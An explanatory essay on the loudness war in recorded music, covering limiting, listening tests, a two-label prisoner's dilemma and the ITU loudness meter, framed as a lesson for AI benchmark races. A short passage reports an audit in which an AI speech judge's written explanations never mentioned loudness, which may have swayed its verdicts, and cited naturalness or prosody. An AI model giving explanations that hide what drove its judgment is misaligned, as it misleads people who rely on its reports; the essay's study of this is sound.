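# How loudness standards changed the incentive for loud recordings, and what the case implies for AI benchmarks and capability races

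## Loudness, proxies and competitive races

The loudness war is a long competition among record companies, producers and engineers to release recordings that sound louder than everyone else's. It began before digital audio but was most intense on compact disc, from the 1990s on. Many engineers and critics said it spoiled the sound of the records, and *The Loudness War* (Vickers, 2010), a paper for the Audio Engineering Society, ended with recommendations for de-escalating it. The incentive changed later, when broadcasters and streaming services used an international standard for measuring loudness to play everything at about the same level. AI developers compete similarly over benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The loudness war is a useful case for them because a measurement standard may have slowed it.

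### Level, peaks and the digital ceiling

Engineers express sound level in decibels (dB), a logarithmic measure of the ratio between two levels. The difference between amplitudes A and B is 20 × log₁₀(A/B) dB, so doubling a signal's amplitude adds about 6 dB and multiplying it by ten adds 20 dB. Roughly speaking, 1 dB is close to the smallest change that people notice, and a rise of 10 dB sounds about twice as loud.

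A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. A CD stores 44,100 of them per second for each channel. Engineers call the largest number the format can hold full scale, written 0 dBFS. All other levels are negative, and a sample at half of full scale is at about −6 dBFS. If an engineer simply turns a recording up until its waves would pass full scale, the tops of the waves are flattened, a form of distortion called clipping.

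The highest sample in a recording is its peak, which is a poor guide to how loud the recording sounds. A drum hit may reach full scale (0 dBFS) for a thousandth of a second, while a held organ chord with much lower peaks sounds louder, because the ear responds to energy over a longer stretch of time. The average level is a better guide, and engineers usually calculate it as the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of the squared samples. The international loudness meter refines this average to fit human hearing better. It measures in LUFS, and a change of 1 LUFS equals a change of 1 decibel. The gap between a track's peak and its measured loudness is its peak-to-loudness ratio. Two recordings that both peak at 0 dBFS can differ by 10 dB in loudness, and the one with the smaller gap is louder. Once a recording peaks at full scale, engineers can make it louder only by shrinking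 this gap.

Engineers use compression to make a recording louder without raising its peak level. A compressor turns the signal down whenever it rises above a chosen threshold; at a ratio of 4:1, a sound 4 dB over the threshold comes out 1 dB over it. A limiter is a compressor with a very high ratio and a very fast reaction, so almost nothing exceeds the threshold. The added loudness comes from the next step, make-up gain, in which the engineer turns up the whole recording until the lowered peaks reach the maximum level again. For example, if the drum hits in a song reach 0 dBFS and nothing else goes above −6 dBFS, the engineer can limit the hits to −6 dBFS and then raise everything by 6 dB. The voice and guitars are then 6 dB louder, and the peak level is unchanged.

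In a University of Colorado doctoral thesis, *Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids*, Croghan (2013) set the peaks of an unmastered 13-second rock clip at −4 dBFS and ran it through a commercial limiter at five thresholds. The limiter applied make-up gain automatically.

| Limiter threshold | Average level (RMS) | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| No limiting | −20.8 dBFS | – |
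| −8 dBFS | −12.9 dBFS | 7.9 dB |
| −12 dBFS | −9.2 dBFS | 11.6 dB |
| −16 dBFS | −6.8 dBFS | 14.1 dB |
| −20 dBFS | −5.7 dBFS | 15.1 dB |
| −24 dBFS | −5.4 dBFS | 15.4 dB |

About 4 dB of each rise is plain gain, because the clip began 4 dB below the ceiling. Limiting produced the rest, with steeply diminishing returns. Lowering the threshold from −16 to −24 dBFS added only 1.3 dB. For comparison, Croghan measured five commercial rock and pop recordings from 2006 to 2011. They averaged −7.2 dBFS, already close to the level where further limiting adds little.

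Digital audio can carry a very wide range between quiet and loud, but popular recordings seldom use it. The *Tutorial for the Handbook for Acoustic Ecology*, a teaching text from Simon Fraser University in Canada, presents this as a paradox. The way people compare recordings is part of the explanation.

### Why the louder copy sounds better

When people hear the same track at two slightly different levels, they tend to prefer the louder version. Ronan, Sazdov and Ward (2014), in *Loudness Normalisation*, attribute this mainly to the ear's uneven response, which makes more of the lowest and highest frequencies audible at higher levels. Listeners therefore hear more bass and treble in the louder copy, and if they don't know that the level has changed, they will easily credit the recording. The paper also passes on a report from the mastering engineer Bob Katz that expert listeners heard more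 space and depth in signals that differed by as little as 0.2 dB. That report is anecdotal, and listeners in one experiment needed a change of 0.5 dB, on average, to notice it within a single programme. Still, researchers who run listening tests take the bias seriously enough to control levels strictly before asking about quality.

Listeners could cancel the advantage with the volume control, but they rarely adjust it for small differences. In the experiments that Ronan and colleagues review, people noticed a loudness difference between different programmes at about 1.24 dB. They were likely to turn the sound down only after a rise of 2 or 3 dB, and to turn it up only after a drop of 6 dB. So a record that is a decibel or two louder than the one before it can keep its advantage, while listeners mostly leave a quieter record as it is.

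Croghan's experiment separates the effect of level from the other effects of limiting. Twenty-four people with normal hearing compared the six versions of the rock clip in pairs, then six versions of a Mozart overture. In one set of trials, where the versions kept the levels that limiting had given them, listeners on average preferred moderate limiting to none. For rock, the preference rose until the threshold reached −12 dBFS and then stayed flat. In the other set, Croghan matched the versions for loudness. Moderate limiting lost its advantage, and the heavily limited versions scored worse than the original. Listeners seem to have preferred moderate limiting mostly because it made the music louder.

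Individual preferences varied a good deal around these averages. When levels were unmatched, nine of the 24 listeners liked the rock clip more with each step of limiting, and one liked it less with each step. The loudness matching, which relied on a computer model of hearing, was also imperfect. Listeners still judged the heavily limited versions to be quieter, and the most limited rock version had an RMS level 1.6 dB below the original. Some of its poor score may therefore come from the same bias toward louder sound, which in this case favored the original.

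Loudness can also affect how listeners judge changes in loudness. Croghan asked listeners which version had the larger changes. When levels were not matched, they tended to pick the limited rock clips over the original, although limiting, if anything, makes such changes smaller. Musicians partly corrected this error at the heavier settings, but non-musicians did not.

The same worry applies to automated judges. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) audits AI models that grade synthetic speech, on the premise that loudness, however noticeable to people, is "invalid evidence" of better speech. One judge, GRM, had a loudness preference near chance once the researchers averaged over clip order, so the results do not show a universal bias. The written explanations are more troubling. In the loudness trials, another judge's explanations (UniSRM's) never included loudness or volume and always included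 prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), naturalness or quality, so a reader could not have told from them whether loudness had played a part.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Record buyers want music that sounds good, which can't be measured directly. A radio programmer with a stack of new singles has time for a few seconds of each, and in such a quick comparison, a single can seem better partly because it is louder. Raising the loudness by 3 dB also takes an engineer only a minute, whereas a better arrangement or performance takes talent and money.

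Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once rewards depend on the measure. Croghan's rock clip shows on a small scale how loudness can stop tracking preference. As the threshold was lowered to −12 dBFS, loudness and preference rose together. Lowering it further to −24 dBFS made the clip another 3.8 dB louder but did not increase preference, and an index of fidelity to the original, on which 1 means a perfect match, fell from 0.73 to 0.62. With the Mozart, preference went down. An engineer whose client paid for loudness would have kept lowering the threshold despite these results.

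Benchmark scores play a similar role in AI. They are quick to compare, buyers and investors treat them as measures of ability, and a developer can sometimes raise a score without a matching gain in ability. The comparison is imperfect because loudness is a physical property that anyone with a copy of the recording can measure again, while a benchmark score depends on which tasks its designers chose and whether those tasks were in the model's training data.

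Goodhart's law leaves something unexplained, though. Many of the people who made loud records disliked them and said so. Why did they not stop?

### A race between two labels

One answer comes from an invented game between two record labels, with numbers chosen only for illustration. Each label releases a record and chooses either a dynamic master, which keeps the music's peaks, or a loud one. A dynamic master is worth 10 to its label. Loud mastering lowers that value by 2 because the record sounds worse. If one record is louder, it draws attention away from the other, which moves 3 from the quieter label's payoff to the louder label's. Each cell gives label A's payoff and then label B's.

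| | B dynamic | B loud |
|---|---|---|
| **A dynamic** | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
| **A loud** | 11, 7 | 8, 8 |

If B stays dynamic, A gets 10 by staying dynamic and 11 by going loud (10 − 2 + 3). If B goes loud, A gets 7 by staying dynamic and 8 by going loud. Going loud is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both go loud and get 8 each instead of 10. Since neither ends up louder than the other, each loses 2 points by going loud and gains nothing in return.

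If a music player brings both records to the same loudness, the transfer falls to zero. A label that goes loud then gets 8 and a label that stays dynamic gets 10, whatever the other does, so both choose dynamic mastering without needing an agreement. In general, with a transfer *t* and a cost *c*, a label gains by going loud exactly when *t* is greater than *c*. A remedy therefore doesn't have to eliminate the transfer, only reduce it below the cost. Since the cost here is 2, cutting the transfer from 3 to 1.5 would end the race, but cutting it to 2.5 would not change either label's choice.

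Both quantities are open to dispute in practice. *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music* reports a test in which listeners with normal hearing compared original recordings with more heavily compressed remasters. They showed no preference for the less compressed music, and their answers were not very consistent when the same music was repeated. If heavy compression does listeners almost no harm, *c* is close to zero and the race does little damage, but a very small transfer is enough to keep it going. If some artists and listeners like the sound of heavy limiting, *c* is negative and loud records will keep appearing even after the transfer disappears. The transfer is also doubtful. Ronan and colleagues cite an argument that people choose what to buy by melody, lyrics and emotion more than by loudness. That may not have slowed the race, because labels act on the advantage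 they believe in, and many record executives believed that loud records sold.

Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined it by how each person's choice affects that person and the other. In the label game, going loud adds 1 to a label's own payoff and takes 3 from its rival's. Because the harm to the rival is larger than the label's own gain, both do better if neither goes loud.

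Schelling, an American economist who later won the Nobel prize, took the paper's first example from ice hockey. After a stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head, *Newsweek* reported that many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said it was foolish to play without a helmet but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", and added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Players who choose to skate without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, according to the Taipei Times (2005). The comparison with the label game is loose, since *Newsweek* also mentioned vanity and fear of ridicule, but in both cases the participants want a rule requiring something that none of them will do alone.

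Schelling also extends the dilemma to larger groups, where the important number is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back even if everyone else refuses. In the label game that number is two, meaning both labels, because a label that holds back alone gets 7 instead of 8. In other games a partial agreement can benefit its members, although those who stay outside do even better. He adds that enforcement usually depends on whether others can observe each person's choice or only the total.

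A helmet rule forbids the tempting choice, so someone has to watch the competitors and punish offenders. A music player that plays every recording at equal loudness leaves labels free to master as loudly as they like, but removes the reward for doing so. This second remedy requires much less of the competitors, but it works only if a third party can take the reward away. For recordings, a third party could, at least in part. It remains to ask whether a shared measure of loudness ended the race to be loud, and whether a shared measure would work among AI developers, whose reward for being ahead may be one that no third party can remove.

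## Why recordings got louder in the CD era, and what it cost

### Jukeboxes, singles and the limits of vinyl

Record makers competed over loudness for decades before the compact disc. Jukeboxes became popular in the 1940s, and their owners often set the volume only once. A record with a higher level than the others stood out, and customers could not turn it down. In a 2014 article in the recording magazine Sound on Sound, Hugh Robjohns repeats the common claim that the race began in the 1950s, when people noticed that customers tended to play the louder records more often, but he cites no figures for it.

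Producers of 7-inch singles soon wanted louder records too, so that their songs would stand out when radio program directors auditioned new releases. Motown's singles were especially loud, and one of the label's engineers later called them notorious in the industry. In the 1960s and 1970s, compilation albums placed hits by different artists side by side. Artists and producers whose song was quieter than the others insisted on a new master.

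Vinyl limited how loud a recording could be. A record's groove carries sound as a sideways wiggle, and louder sounds need wider wiggles. These take up more space, so a loud side holds less music, and if the groove bends too sharply, the needle can't follow it. Bob Ludwig's original cut of *Led Zeppelin II* (1969) was so loud that some pickup cartridges lost the groove, and the label recalled the album and issued a quieter version. Nobody had to enforce the limit, because customers returned records that exceeded it. As Robjohns notes, even the loudest vinyl therefore kept reasonable dynamics.

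### The compact disc and the look-ahead limiter

A CD plays properly however loud its music is. Full scale (0 dBFS) limits only the peaks, so an engineer can push the average level as close to them as the processing allows. Robjohns adds that digital recording changed how engineers set levels. Analog engineers worked to a nominal average level and left room above it, called headroom, for musical peaks. Early digital converters performed poorly at low levels, so engineers let the peaks come close to 0 dBFS to get the best sound. As this became normal practice, engineers stopped leaving headroom.

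The change took years to show. In the 1980s many engineers still used analog-style needle meters with zero set 18 or 20 dB below full scale. Rock songs of that decade averaged about −16.8 dBFS RMS. By the early 1990s, the peaks on a typical rock or pop CD came within about 3 dB of full scale and occasionally reached it.

In 1994 the audio company Waves released the L1, the first mass-produced digital limiter with look-ahead. A conventional limiter can respond to a peak only once it has arrived. A look-ahead limiter briefly delays the music in a memory buffer, so it can detect each peak and lower the gain before the peak reaches the output. Engineers could now take several decibels off the peaks of a finished mix without any sample exceeding the ceiling.

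Oasis's *(What's the Story) Morning Glory?*, released the following year, has an RMS level of about −8 dBFS on many tracks. That is almost 9 dB above the average for 1980s rock, or nearly twice as loud to the ear. The two figures come from different people, and engineers use two RMS conventions that differ by 3 dB, so the real gap could be nearer 6 or 12 dB. Either way, the album was exceptionally loud for 1995. The Red Hot Chili Peppers' *Californication* (1999) went further and has prominent clipping throughout. *Stylus Magazine* reported that even buyers with no interest in hi-fi complained about it.

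Typical records also got louder, though they did not go as far as the Oasis album. For *'Dynamic Range' & The Loudness War* (Sound on Sound, 2011), Emmanuel Deruty collected 4,500 tracks from best-selling and acclaimed albums of 1969 to 2010, left out those that showed signs of later remastering, and set each track's highest peak to 0 dBFS. He found that the median RMS level rose continuously from 1982 to 2005, and that records at the end of that period were about 5 dB louder than those of the 1970s. The share of samples just below full scale also climbed steeply after 1990, which is consistent with engineers using digital limiters or letting the music clip.

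Older music also got louder when it was reissued or put on compilations. The Cure's reissues of their pre-1990 albums, which began in 2004, are generally about 5 dB louder than the originals. The band's new records had already jumped by 6 dB between *Wish* (1992) and *Wild Mood Swings* (1996). Vickers provides sound samples from two releases of Chris Isaak's "Wicked Game". The 1989 album version scores 13 on a dynamic-range meter, while the version on a 2006 greatest-hits collection scores 7 and has audible bass clipping in the chorus. Despite its name, the meter measures the gap between peak and average level, according to Deruty. Some remasters were more restrained. Deruty found that most of the 2007 edition of Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* has very little limiting, and only the finale, "Eclipse", is much louder than the original.

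### *Death Magnetic*

Metallica's *Death Magnetic* brought the dispute into the general press in 2008. The average level on the CD is so high that the peaks exceed the digital maximum and distort. Ted Jensen, who worked on the mastering, criticized the production approach. The band's management said that 98 percent of fans were happy with the album's "exciting" sound, according to MEL Magazine. The same songs were also available in the video game *Guitar Hero*, in a version with much less clipping and much larger peaks that had apparently skipped the final mastering. People who owned the CD went looking for the game version, and more than 22,000 signed a petition asking for a new master.

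Listeners normally prefer the louder of two copies, but here many preferred the quieter one, which suggests that people with no training could easily hear the distortion on the CD. We cannot infer what share of buyers minded, because people who sign petitions select themselves. The two versions may also differ in more than limiting.

Deruty's measurements help explain why *Death Magnetic* caused more trouble than other records. The gap between its peak and average levels is extremely small compared with the rest of his 4,500 tracks. Albums by Kanye West and 50 Cent come close, but their percussive arrangements suit heavy limiting. Metallica's distorted guitars play at a nearly constant level, so limiting left the album dense from beginning to end. Only three other songs, all by MGMT, had such a small gap and so little variation over time. Deruty concludes that the mastering clashed with the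 style of the music.

### Who asked for more level

Angelo Montrone, a vice-president at One Haven Music, a Sony company, wrote in an open letter in August 2006 that some mastering engineers were making records louder against their will, while others did it before anyone asked, to get the attention of industry heads. The second practice was harder to stop. Mastering engineers worked from job to job, and a client who compared two test masters for a few seconds each might well choose the louder one, so even an engineer who disliked loud records had a reason to make them.

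Labels also watched each other closely. In The Independent's *Abbey Road Studios and remastered music*, the engineer and musician Jude Rawlins described a record company that insisted on remasters "half a decibel louder" than a rival's. That is less than half the difference listeners needed to notice a change in the experiments Ronan and colleagues reviewed, so the label was trying to beat its rival's number by a margin most buyers could not have heard.

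Some artists had demanded louder masters since the days of compilation albums, but others disliked the results. Bob Dylan said in 2006 that modern records were "atrocious" and sounded like static. When Bob Ludwig mastered Guns N' Roses' *Chinese Democracy* in 2008, he offered three versions, and Axl Rose and the co-producer Caram Costanzo picked the one with the least compression. Ludwig wrote that he was "floored", which suggests that clients rarely made that choice. He credited the backlash among fans and the press against heavily compressed records. Rose could also ignore the competition more easily than most artists, because fans had awaited the album for years and it didn't have to win a ten-second comparison with other records.

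Loud masters gained less from radio play than labels assumed, though radio was often the stated reason for making them. Popular stations run all their music through their own compressors and limiters, which bring loud and quiet recordings to nearly the same level before transmission. A loud single could still impress the program director choosing what to play, but it lost most of its loudness advantage on the air.

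Opponents of loud mastering first tried persuasion. Charles Dye, John Ralston and Allen Wagner founded the nonprofit Turn Me Up! in 2007 to certify albums with a suitable dynamic range. Certified albums could carry a sticker so buyers would know the record was quiet on purpose. As of 2019, the group had not produced an objective test for certification. In March 2010 the mastering engineer Ian Shepherd held the first Dynamic Range Day, an online event to promote the view that dynamic music sounds better. Equipment makers including Shure and Solid State Logic later backed it, as did well-known engineers.

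These campaigns may have changed some people's taste, and the backlash that Ludwig described shows that complaints could reach a client, but they did not change the reward for loudness. A label that joined still had the quieter record in any direct comparison and lost attention to labels that stayed out, as in the game between two labels. A sticker could have made up for that only if buyers valued it enough to offset the lost attention, and Turn Me Up! could not make them do so. It also could not detect or punish a label that praised dynamics in public and ordered loud masters in private. Shepherd himself expected the solution to come from players that equalize loudness. Vickers wrote that Apple could remove most of the remaining justification for loud records by changing one default setting in iTunes.

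### Did loud records sell better?

Labels may have gained few sales in return for the damage, because there is little evidence that louder recordings sell better. Vickers's 2010 paper reviews existing evidence, without a sales experiment of its own, and finds reasons to doubt that they do. Dave Viney's 2008 master's thesis at the London College of Music found no significant correlation between loudness and commercial success. Croghan reviewed the question in 2013 and found only limited evidence that more heavily compressed music sells better.

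The lack of a correlation between loudness and commercial success is weaker evidence than it seems. When nearly every label masters loudly, the remaining differences in level are small, and the song, the artist's fame and the marketing budget can easily hide their effect. Executives worried about how a record would do if it alone were quiet, and testing that would require a label to release the same single at two levels in comparable markets. Individual hits can't settle it either. *Morning Glory* was unusually loud and hugely popular, but Daft Punk's *Random Access Memories*, whose mixing engineer said the team never tried to make it loud, was also one of the biggest albums of 2013 and won five Grammy Awards.

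The belief behind the loudness race had little support, but nobody disproved it. Keeping up was the safe choice for an individual label, because the possible loss from a quiet single was unknown and would fall on whoever had approved it.

### What listeners hear when levels match

Many tests of limiting don't match the versions for loudness, so they partly measure listeners' bias toward louder sound. In *The Effect of Dynamic Range Compression on Loudness and Quality Perception*, Wendl and Lee (2014) limited rock, jazz and electronic music, reducing the gap between peak and average levels from 15 dB to 9 dB in 1 dB steps. Quality ratings rose with perceived loudness for rock and jazz, but not for electronic music. These results suggest that the link between loudness and perceived quality varies by genre, but they are little evidence of whether limiting does harm.

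Researchers can isolate the harm only if they first match the levels. Croghan did this in the rock and Mozart experiment, which had appeared in 2012 as a journal article with Kathryn Arehart and James Kates. Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen compared commercial remasters with the original releases in *Perceptual Effects of Dynamic Range Compression in Popular Music Recordings* (2014). Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde did their own processing of an unreleased band recording in *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* (2017).

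| Test | Listeners | What they compared at matched levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croghan | 24, of whom 14 were musicians | A rock clip and a Mozart clip, each in six versions from no limiting to very heavy | Mild limiting made no difference; heavy limiting scored lower |
| Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen | 22 university music students | 15 songs, the original against a more compressed remaster | 54.4% of choices went to the original, too few to rule out chance |
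| Campbell and colleagues | 130, average age 22 | A pop clip in 13 versions, with different kinds and amounts of compression | Listeners disliked heavy limiting, most of all on the complete mix |

As limiting increased in Croghan's study, listeners began to like the rock clip less somewhere between the versions that had measured −9.2 and −6.8 dBFS before matching. The Oasis album and the average of Croghan's five commercial recordings both fall inside that range, with the average nearer the louder end. The industry seems to have settled near the point where listeners begin to mind, at least for music like this clip. Listeners began to like the Mozart less sooner, at the second step of limiting. Musicians' and non-musicians' preferences did not differ significantly, so trained listeners are not the only ones sensitive to heavy limiting.

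Croghan also tested 18 hearing-aid users with an average age of 70. For them, too, limiting lowered the quality of the Mozart, but not of the rock clip. Both experiments used the same two short excerpts, so they show more clearly that the damage depends on the music than how much limiting it takes to damage music in general.

In Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen's study, students heard each pair twice, in random order, and could replay it as often as they liked. They changed their minds on 46 percent of the repeats, close to the 50 percent expected if they had guessed every time. The researchers conclude that listeners are less sensitive to compression than critics believe, and that compression has little audible effect apart from added loudness and, at high settings, clipping.

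Campbell and colleagues are skeptical of this because the sample was small and the statistical test weak. They also suspect that some students already knew the songs and preferred the version they were used to. The remasters also differed from the originals in other ways, such as tone and stereo width, a possibility Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen mention themselves. Improving a song's tonal balance may offset the harm from limiting it. Their test is therefore more useful for judging whether a remaster sounds worse overall, as a buyer would, than for isolating the effect of the limiter. For these 15 songs, the remasters sounded hardly any worse.

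Campbell and colleagues recorded a five-piece pop band on eight tracks without processing, then applied compression (at a ratio of 1.8:1) or limiting (at 10:1) to separate tracks, groups of tracks or the complete mix. The moderate setting acted on the loudest 8 percent of the samples and the heavy setting on the loudest 25 percent. Listeners preferred moderate compression applied to fewer sounds at a time. The researchers' explanation is that when a limiter works on a complete mix, a peak from the bass drum also turns down the singer, although the voice alone would never have reached the threshold. Processing several sounds together also generates new frequencies that were in none of them.

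Mastering engineers usually receive a finished mix, so a loud master normally involves the kind of limiting these listeners liked least. The result calls for caution, though, because the test used a single ten-second mono clip and the limiter released within 5 milliseconds, which is shorter than one cycle of a low bass note. A release that fast distorts bass more than a careful engineer would allow.

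Professionals hear the effects more reliably, but they still miss some. In *The Perception of Hyper-Compression by Mastering Engineers*, 20 engineers took an ABX test, in which the listener hears two versions and then says which of them a third clip matches. On average they succeeded in 17 of 24 conditions, so engineers who say they can hear the damage are mostly right.

Another weakness of listening tests is that people get used to what they hear. Campbell and colleagues describe a 1950s experiment by a researcher named Kirk, in which 210 college students preferred recordings with a restricted frequency range to full-range ones, perhaps because they had grown up with AM radio. Some of them then attended thirteen 40-minute sessions of full-range music and came to prefer it. Another group heard only restricted recordings, and its preference shifted toward those. If limiting works the same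 way, young listeners today should like it. But the 130 people in the 2017 test, who were mostly born in the 1990s and grew up with loud CDs, disliked heavy limiting, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as nostalgia.

### Smaller peaks, but the same contrast

Critics often say that the loudness war destroyed the dynamics of popular music, meaning the contrast between loud and quiet. Suhas Sreedhar made a well-known version of this criticism in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007. Deruty's measurements support part of it. By a simplified measure, the gap between peak and average level grew during the 1970s, stayed about the same in the 1980s and then shrank sharply. By 2010 it was 3 dB smaller than at the start of the 1980s.

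But this gap mostly concerns very short events, such as a snare drum hit. To measure the contrast between a quiet verse and a loud chorus, Deruty used loudness range, which the European Broadcasting Union had just defined. Software measures loudness over three-second stretches of a track and discards the silent and unusually quiet ones. It then ignores the quietest 10 percent and the loudest 5 percent of the rest. The loudness range is the difference in loudness between the quietest and loudest stretches that remain.

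Among the 4,500 tracks, loudness range fell during the 1970s, held steady until 1991 and showed no clear decline after that. Deruty repeated the analysis with windows from 0.05 to 12.8 seconds and again found no clear effect of the loudness war. Damien Tardieu, a signal-processing specialist at the Paris institute IRCAM, ran similar measurements on 20,000 songs picked at random from the EMI catalogue. Limiting increased sharply after 1990 there too, and loudness range didn't fall. The EMI dates are less reliable because they come from copyright notices, and some older songs appear under the year of a later compilation. Still, the results from the two collections agree. Deruty and Tardieu later argued in a paper for the Audio Engineering Society that Sreedhar had confused the peak-to-average gap with musical dynamics.

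It is puzzling that engineers could limit nearly everything harder without shrinking the average loudness range, because limiting a given recording does reduce its range. In Deruty's example, limiting a track with the threshold 6 dB below the peaks raised the quiet passages by 6 dB and the loud ones by 5 dB, so the contrast shrank by 1 dB. Lowering the threshold by another 6 dB raised the quiet passages by 6 dB more but the loud ones by only 3 dB more, which brought the total loss of contrast to 4 dB.

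Deruty could hear heavy limiting on many of the newer tracks, so he rejects the explanation that engineers used the limiters gently enough to do no harm. He thinks the music itself changed. Rap producers of the 1990s used sparse arrangements with very loud drums, and later pop often set a bare verse against a dense chorus. He compares the Beatles' "Come Together" with Lady Gaga's "Telephone", whose level varies more between sections. If he is right, the newer recordings had more contrast before mastering, and the limiters then removed some of it. The average would then have stayed steady even though limiting made each record less dynamic than it would have been. Measuring that loss would require comparing the unmastered mixes of many songs with the released versions. Deruty had only the released versions, so his explanation remains a plausible guess.

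Shepherd and the mastering engineer Bob Katz object to using loudness range to measure dynamics. They say it describes how a track's level changes over its course, while the dynamic quality people hear depends more on how far the peaks rise above the measured loudness. This peak-to-loudness ratio shrank throughout the 1990s. Deruty's own figures show much the same thing, so the two sides agree about the recordings but disagree about which property to call "dynamics".

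Which of two recordings varies more in loudness can depend on the time window used to measure them. Deruty compared Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit" with a minimal techno track by Plastikman. Over two-second windows, the Nirvana song varies more because of its soft verses and loud choruses. Over windows of a tenth of a second, the techno track varies more because of its dry, loud drums. A limiter acts on these faster changes. The measurements support the complaint that drums lost their impact much better than the complaint that quiet verses disappeared.

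Deruty and Pachet (2015), in *The MIR Perspective on the Evolution of Dynamics in Mainstream Music*, measured short-term and long-term dynamics separately in 7,200 tracks from 1967 to 2014. They date the height of the loudness war to 2007. They also found that its influence was strong enough to override the effect of genre, so that a record's release date had become a better guide to its dynamics than its genre. This is evidence that records also became less varied from one another, which no test of a single song can detect.

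### Damage and taste

Clipping, the best-documented damage, flattens the peaks of the sound wave. Anyone can find the flattened peaks in the file, and turning the volume down doesn't restore them. AES's *Loudness Wars* (2013), a convention workshop, called two decades of musical heritage damaged because such processing is irreversible. The discs people bought can't be repaired, but a label that has kept the earlier mixes or the separate tracks can make a new version. Rush's *Vapor Trails* (2002), a frequent target of complaints, got a new mix in 2013, and a 2015 remaster of *Death Magnetic* doesn't have the problems of the original CD.

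The harm from heavy limiting without clipping is less certain. The matched-level tests suggest that it makes some music, especially classical, sound worse to most people, and that moderate limiting does little or no harm. Much also depends on what the artist wants. Robjohns accepts that very heavy compression has become part of the sound of some genres. Deruty points to Nine Inch Nails' "Closer", which builds by getting denser while its peaks stay at the same height. Heavy limiting had a similar effect on "A Strange Day" in a 2005 remaster of the Cure's *Pornography*. The band had made the end of the song fade and swell by playing softer and louder, and the remaster turned much of that into changes of density. Deruty says he likes both editions of the album, but the remaster altered a recording that the band had finished more than twenty years earlier, whereas Trent Reznor of Nine Inch Nails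 chose the effect when he made "Closer".

Claims about listeners' health have the least support. Many critics say that loud records are tiring, but the nearest evidence Croghan cites is about speech. People had to make more effort to follow one of two voices when both were heavily compressed. In a 2010 paper, Vickers argued that compressed music might do more harm to hearing, assuming that damage depends on the total sound energy reaching the ear. A year later, the researcher Susan Rogers questioned this, citing work that attributes damage far more to short, sudden bursts of sound than to continuous noise. If that is right, limiting drum hits could even protect the ear slightly. Vickers has since said that he is rethinking that part of the paper and considers the matter unsettled.

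## How the international loudness meter works

### What the older meters missed

Heavy limiting broke no technical rule, because the meters that record makers and broadcasters relied on did not measure loudness.

Broadcast engineers mostly relied on two meters. The VU (volume unit) meter has a needle that follows the signal's voltage, smoothed over about a third of a second. The peak programme meter reacts within about a hundredth of a second and falls back slowly so that engineers can read the peaks. According to Free TV Australia's *Measurement and Management of Loudness for TV Broadcasting* (2018), neither accurately measures how loud a programme seems, because perceived loudness also depends on the balance of bass and treble and especially on compression.

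An advertiser could easily exploit this by limiting a commercial until nearly all of its sound was just under the permitted peak. A drama, which needs room for occasional high peaks, would sound much quieter under the same rule. Records differ in the same way. Lund's *ITU-R BS.1770 Revisited*, a paper from the equipment maker TC Electronic, lists AC/DC's "Rock 'n' Roll Train" at −9.0 LUFS and Donald Fagen's "I.G.Y." at −19.3 LUFS, although both peak at −1 dBFS. A station that matched their peaks would play the AC/DC track about 10 dB louder.

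When an engineer limits a song's drum hits and then turns the whole song up, a loudness meter's reading rises by nearly the same amount, and a player that equalizes measured loudness turns the song back down. For this to work, the reading must match perceived loudness closely enough that engineers can't find another easy way to make a song sound louder.

### Ten commercial meters and a simple formula

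The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, wanted one method of measuring loudness that broadcasters everywhere could use. Its researchers began by asking people to compare loudness by ear. Each listener switched between a clip from real television or radio and a fixed recording of a woman speaking English, and adjusted the clip in steps of 0.25 decibels (dB) until the two seemed equally loud. If the clip had to be turned down by 5 dB, it was 5 dB louder than the speech. In the first round, 97 listeners at five sites around the world did this for 96 clips.

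Soulodre (2004) then tested how well ten loudness meters, submitted by companies and research organizations, could predict the listeners' settings. Soulodre added two basic formulas as a baseline. Both averaged the squared signal, but one filtered out some of the bass first. The filtered formula did best, with a correlation of 0.982 between its predictions and the listeners' settings, although some of the meters built on detailed models of hearing were statistically tied with it. The unfiltered formula did almost as well.

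Some competitors objected that the clips were too narrow a sample. The organizers invited them to send harder ones, and two did. Twenty listeners matched 96 new clips, about half of them music. A third round used 144 clips in mono, stereo and surround sound. By then the researchers had extended the formula to several channels, and it reached a correlation of 0.977 over all 336 clips, according to ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), the current edition of the standard.

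The second round is the most convincing part of this evidence, because rivals supplied clips they expected the formula to get wrong, and its correlation there was 0.985. A high correlation doesn't show the typical error in decibels, though, and correlations tend to be higher when the clips differ widely in loudness. A more accurate method may also have been available. Crockett, Seefeldt and Smithers (2004), of Dolby Laboratories, reported that their modified hearing model did better than simple power measurements on listening data from outside the ITU study. They had developed the model for the ITU study, so they had an interest in the result.

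### From samples to a single number

The ITU published the method in 2006 as Recommendation ITU-R BS.1770. The calculation starts with two filters, together called K-weighting. The first raises the treble by about 4 dB, from around 1,700 Hz upward, to imitate the effect of a listener's head on incoming sound. The second cuts the deepest bass. The meter then squares the filtered samples of each channel and averages them, which gives one mean square per channel, written *z*. A weighted sum of these gives the loudness:

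L = −0.691 + 10 × log₁₀(Σ G·z)

The weight *G* is 1 for the left, right and center channels and 1.41 for the surround channels, because sounds from behind may seem louder. The calculation leaves out the low-frequency channel that feeds a subwoofer in surround systems. The constant −0.691 cancels the boost that the filters give to a reference tone of 997 Hz. If that tone reaches full scale in one channel, its mean square is ½ and the reading is 10 × log₁₀(½), or −3.01. The same tone in both stereo channels gives a reading of 0. The ITU calls the unit LKFS, and European broadcasters call the same unit LUFS.

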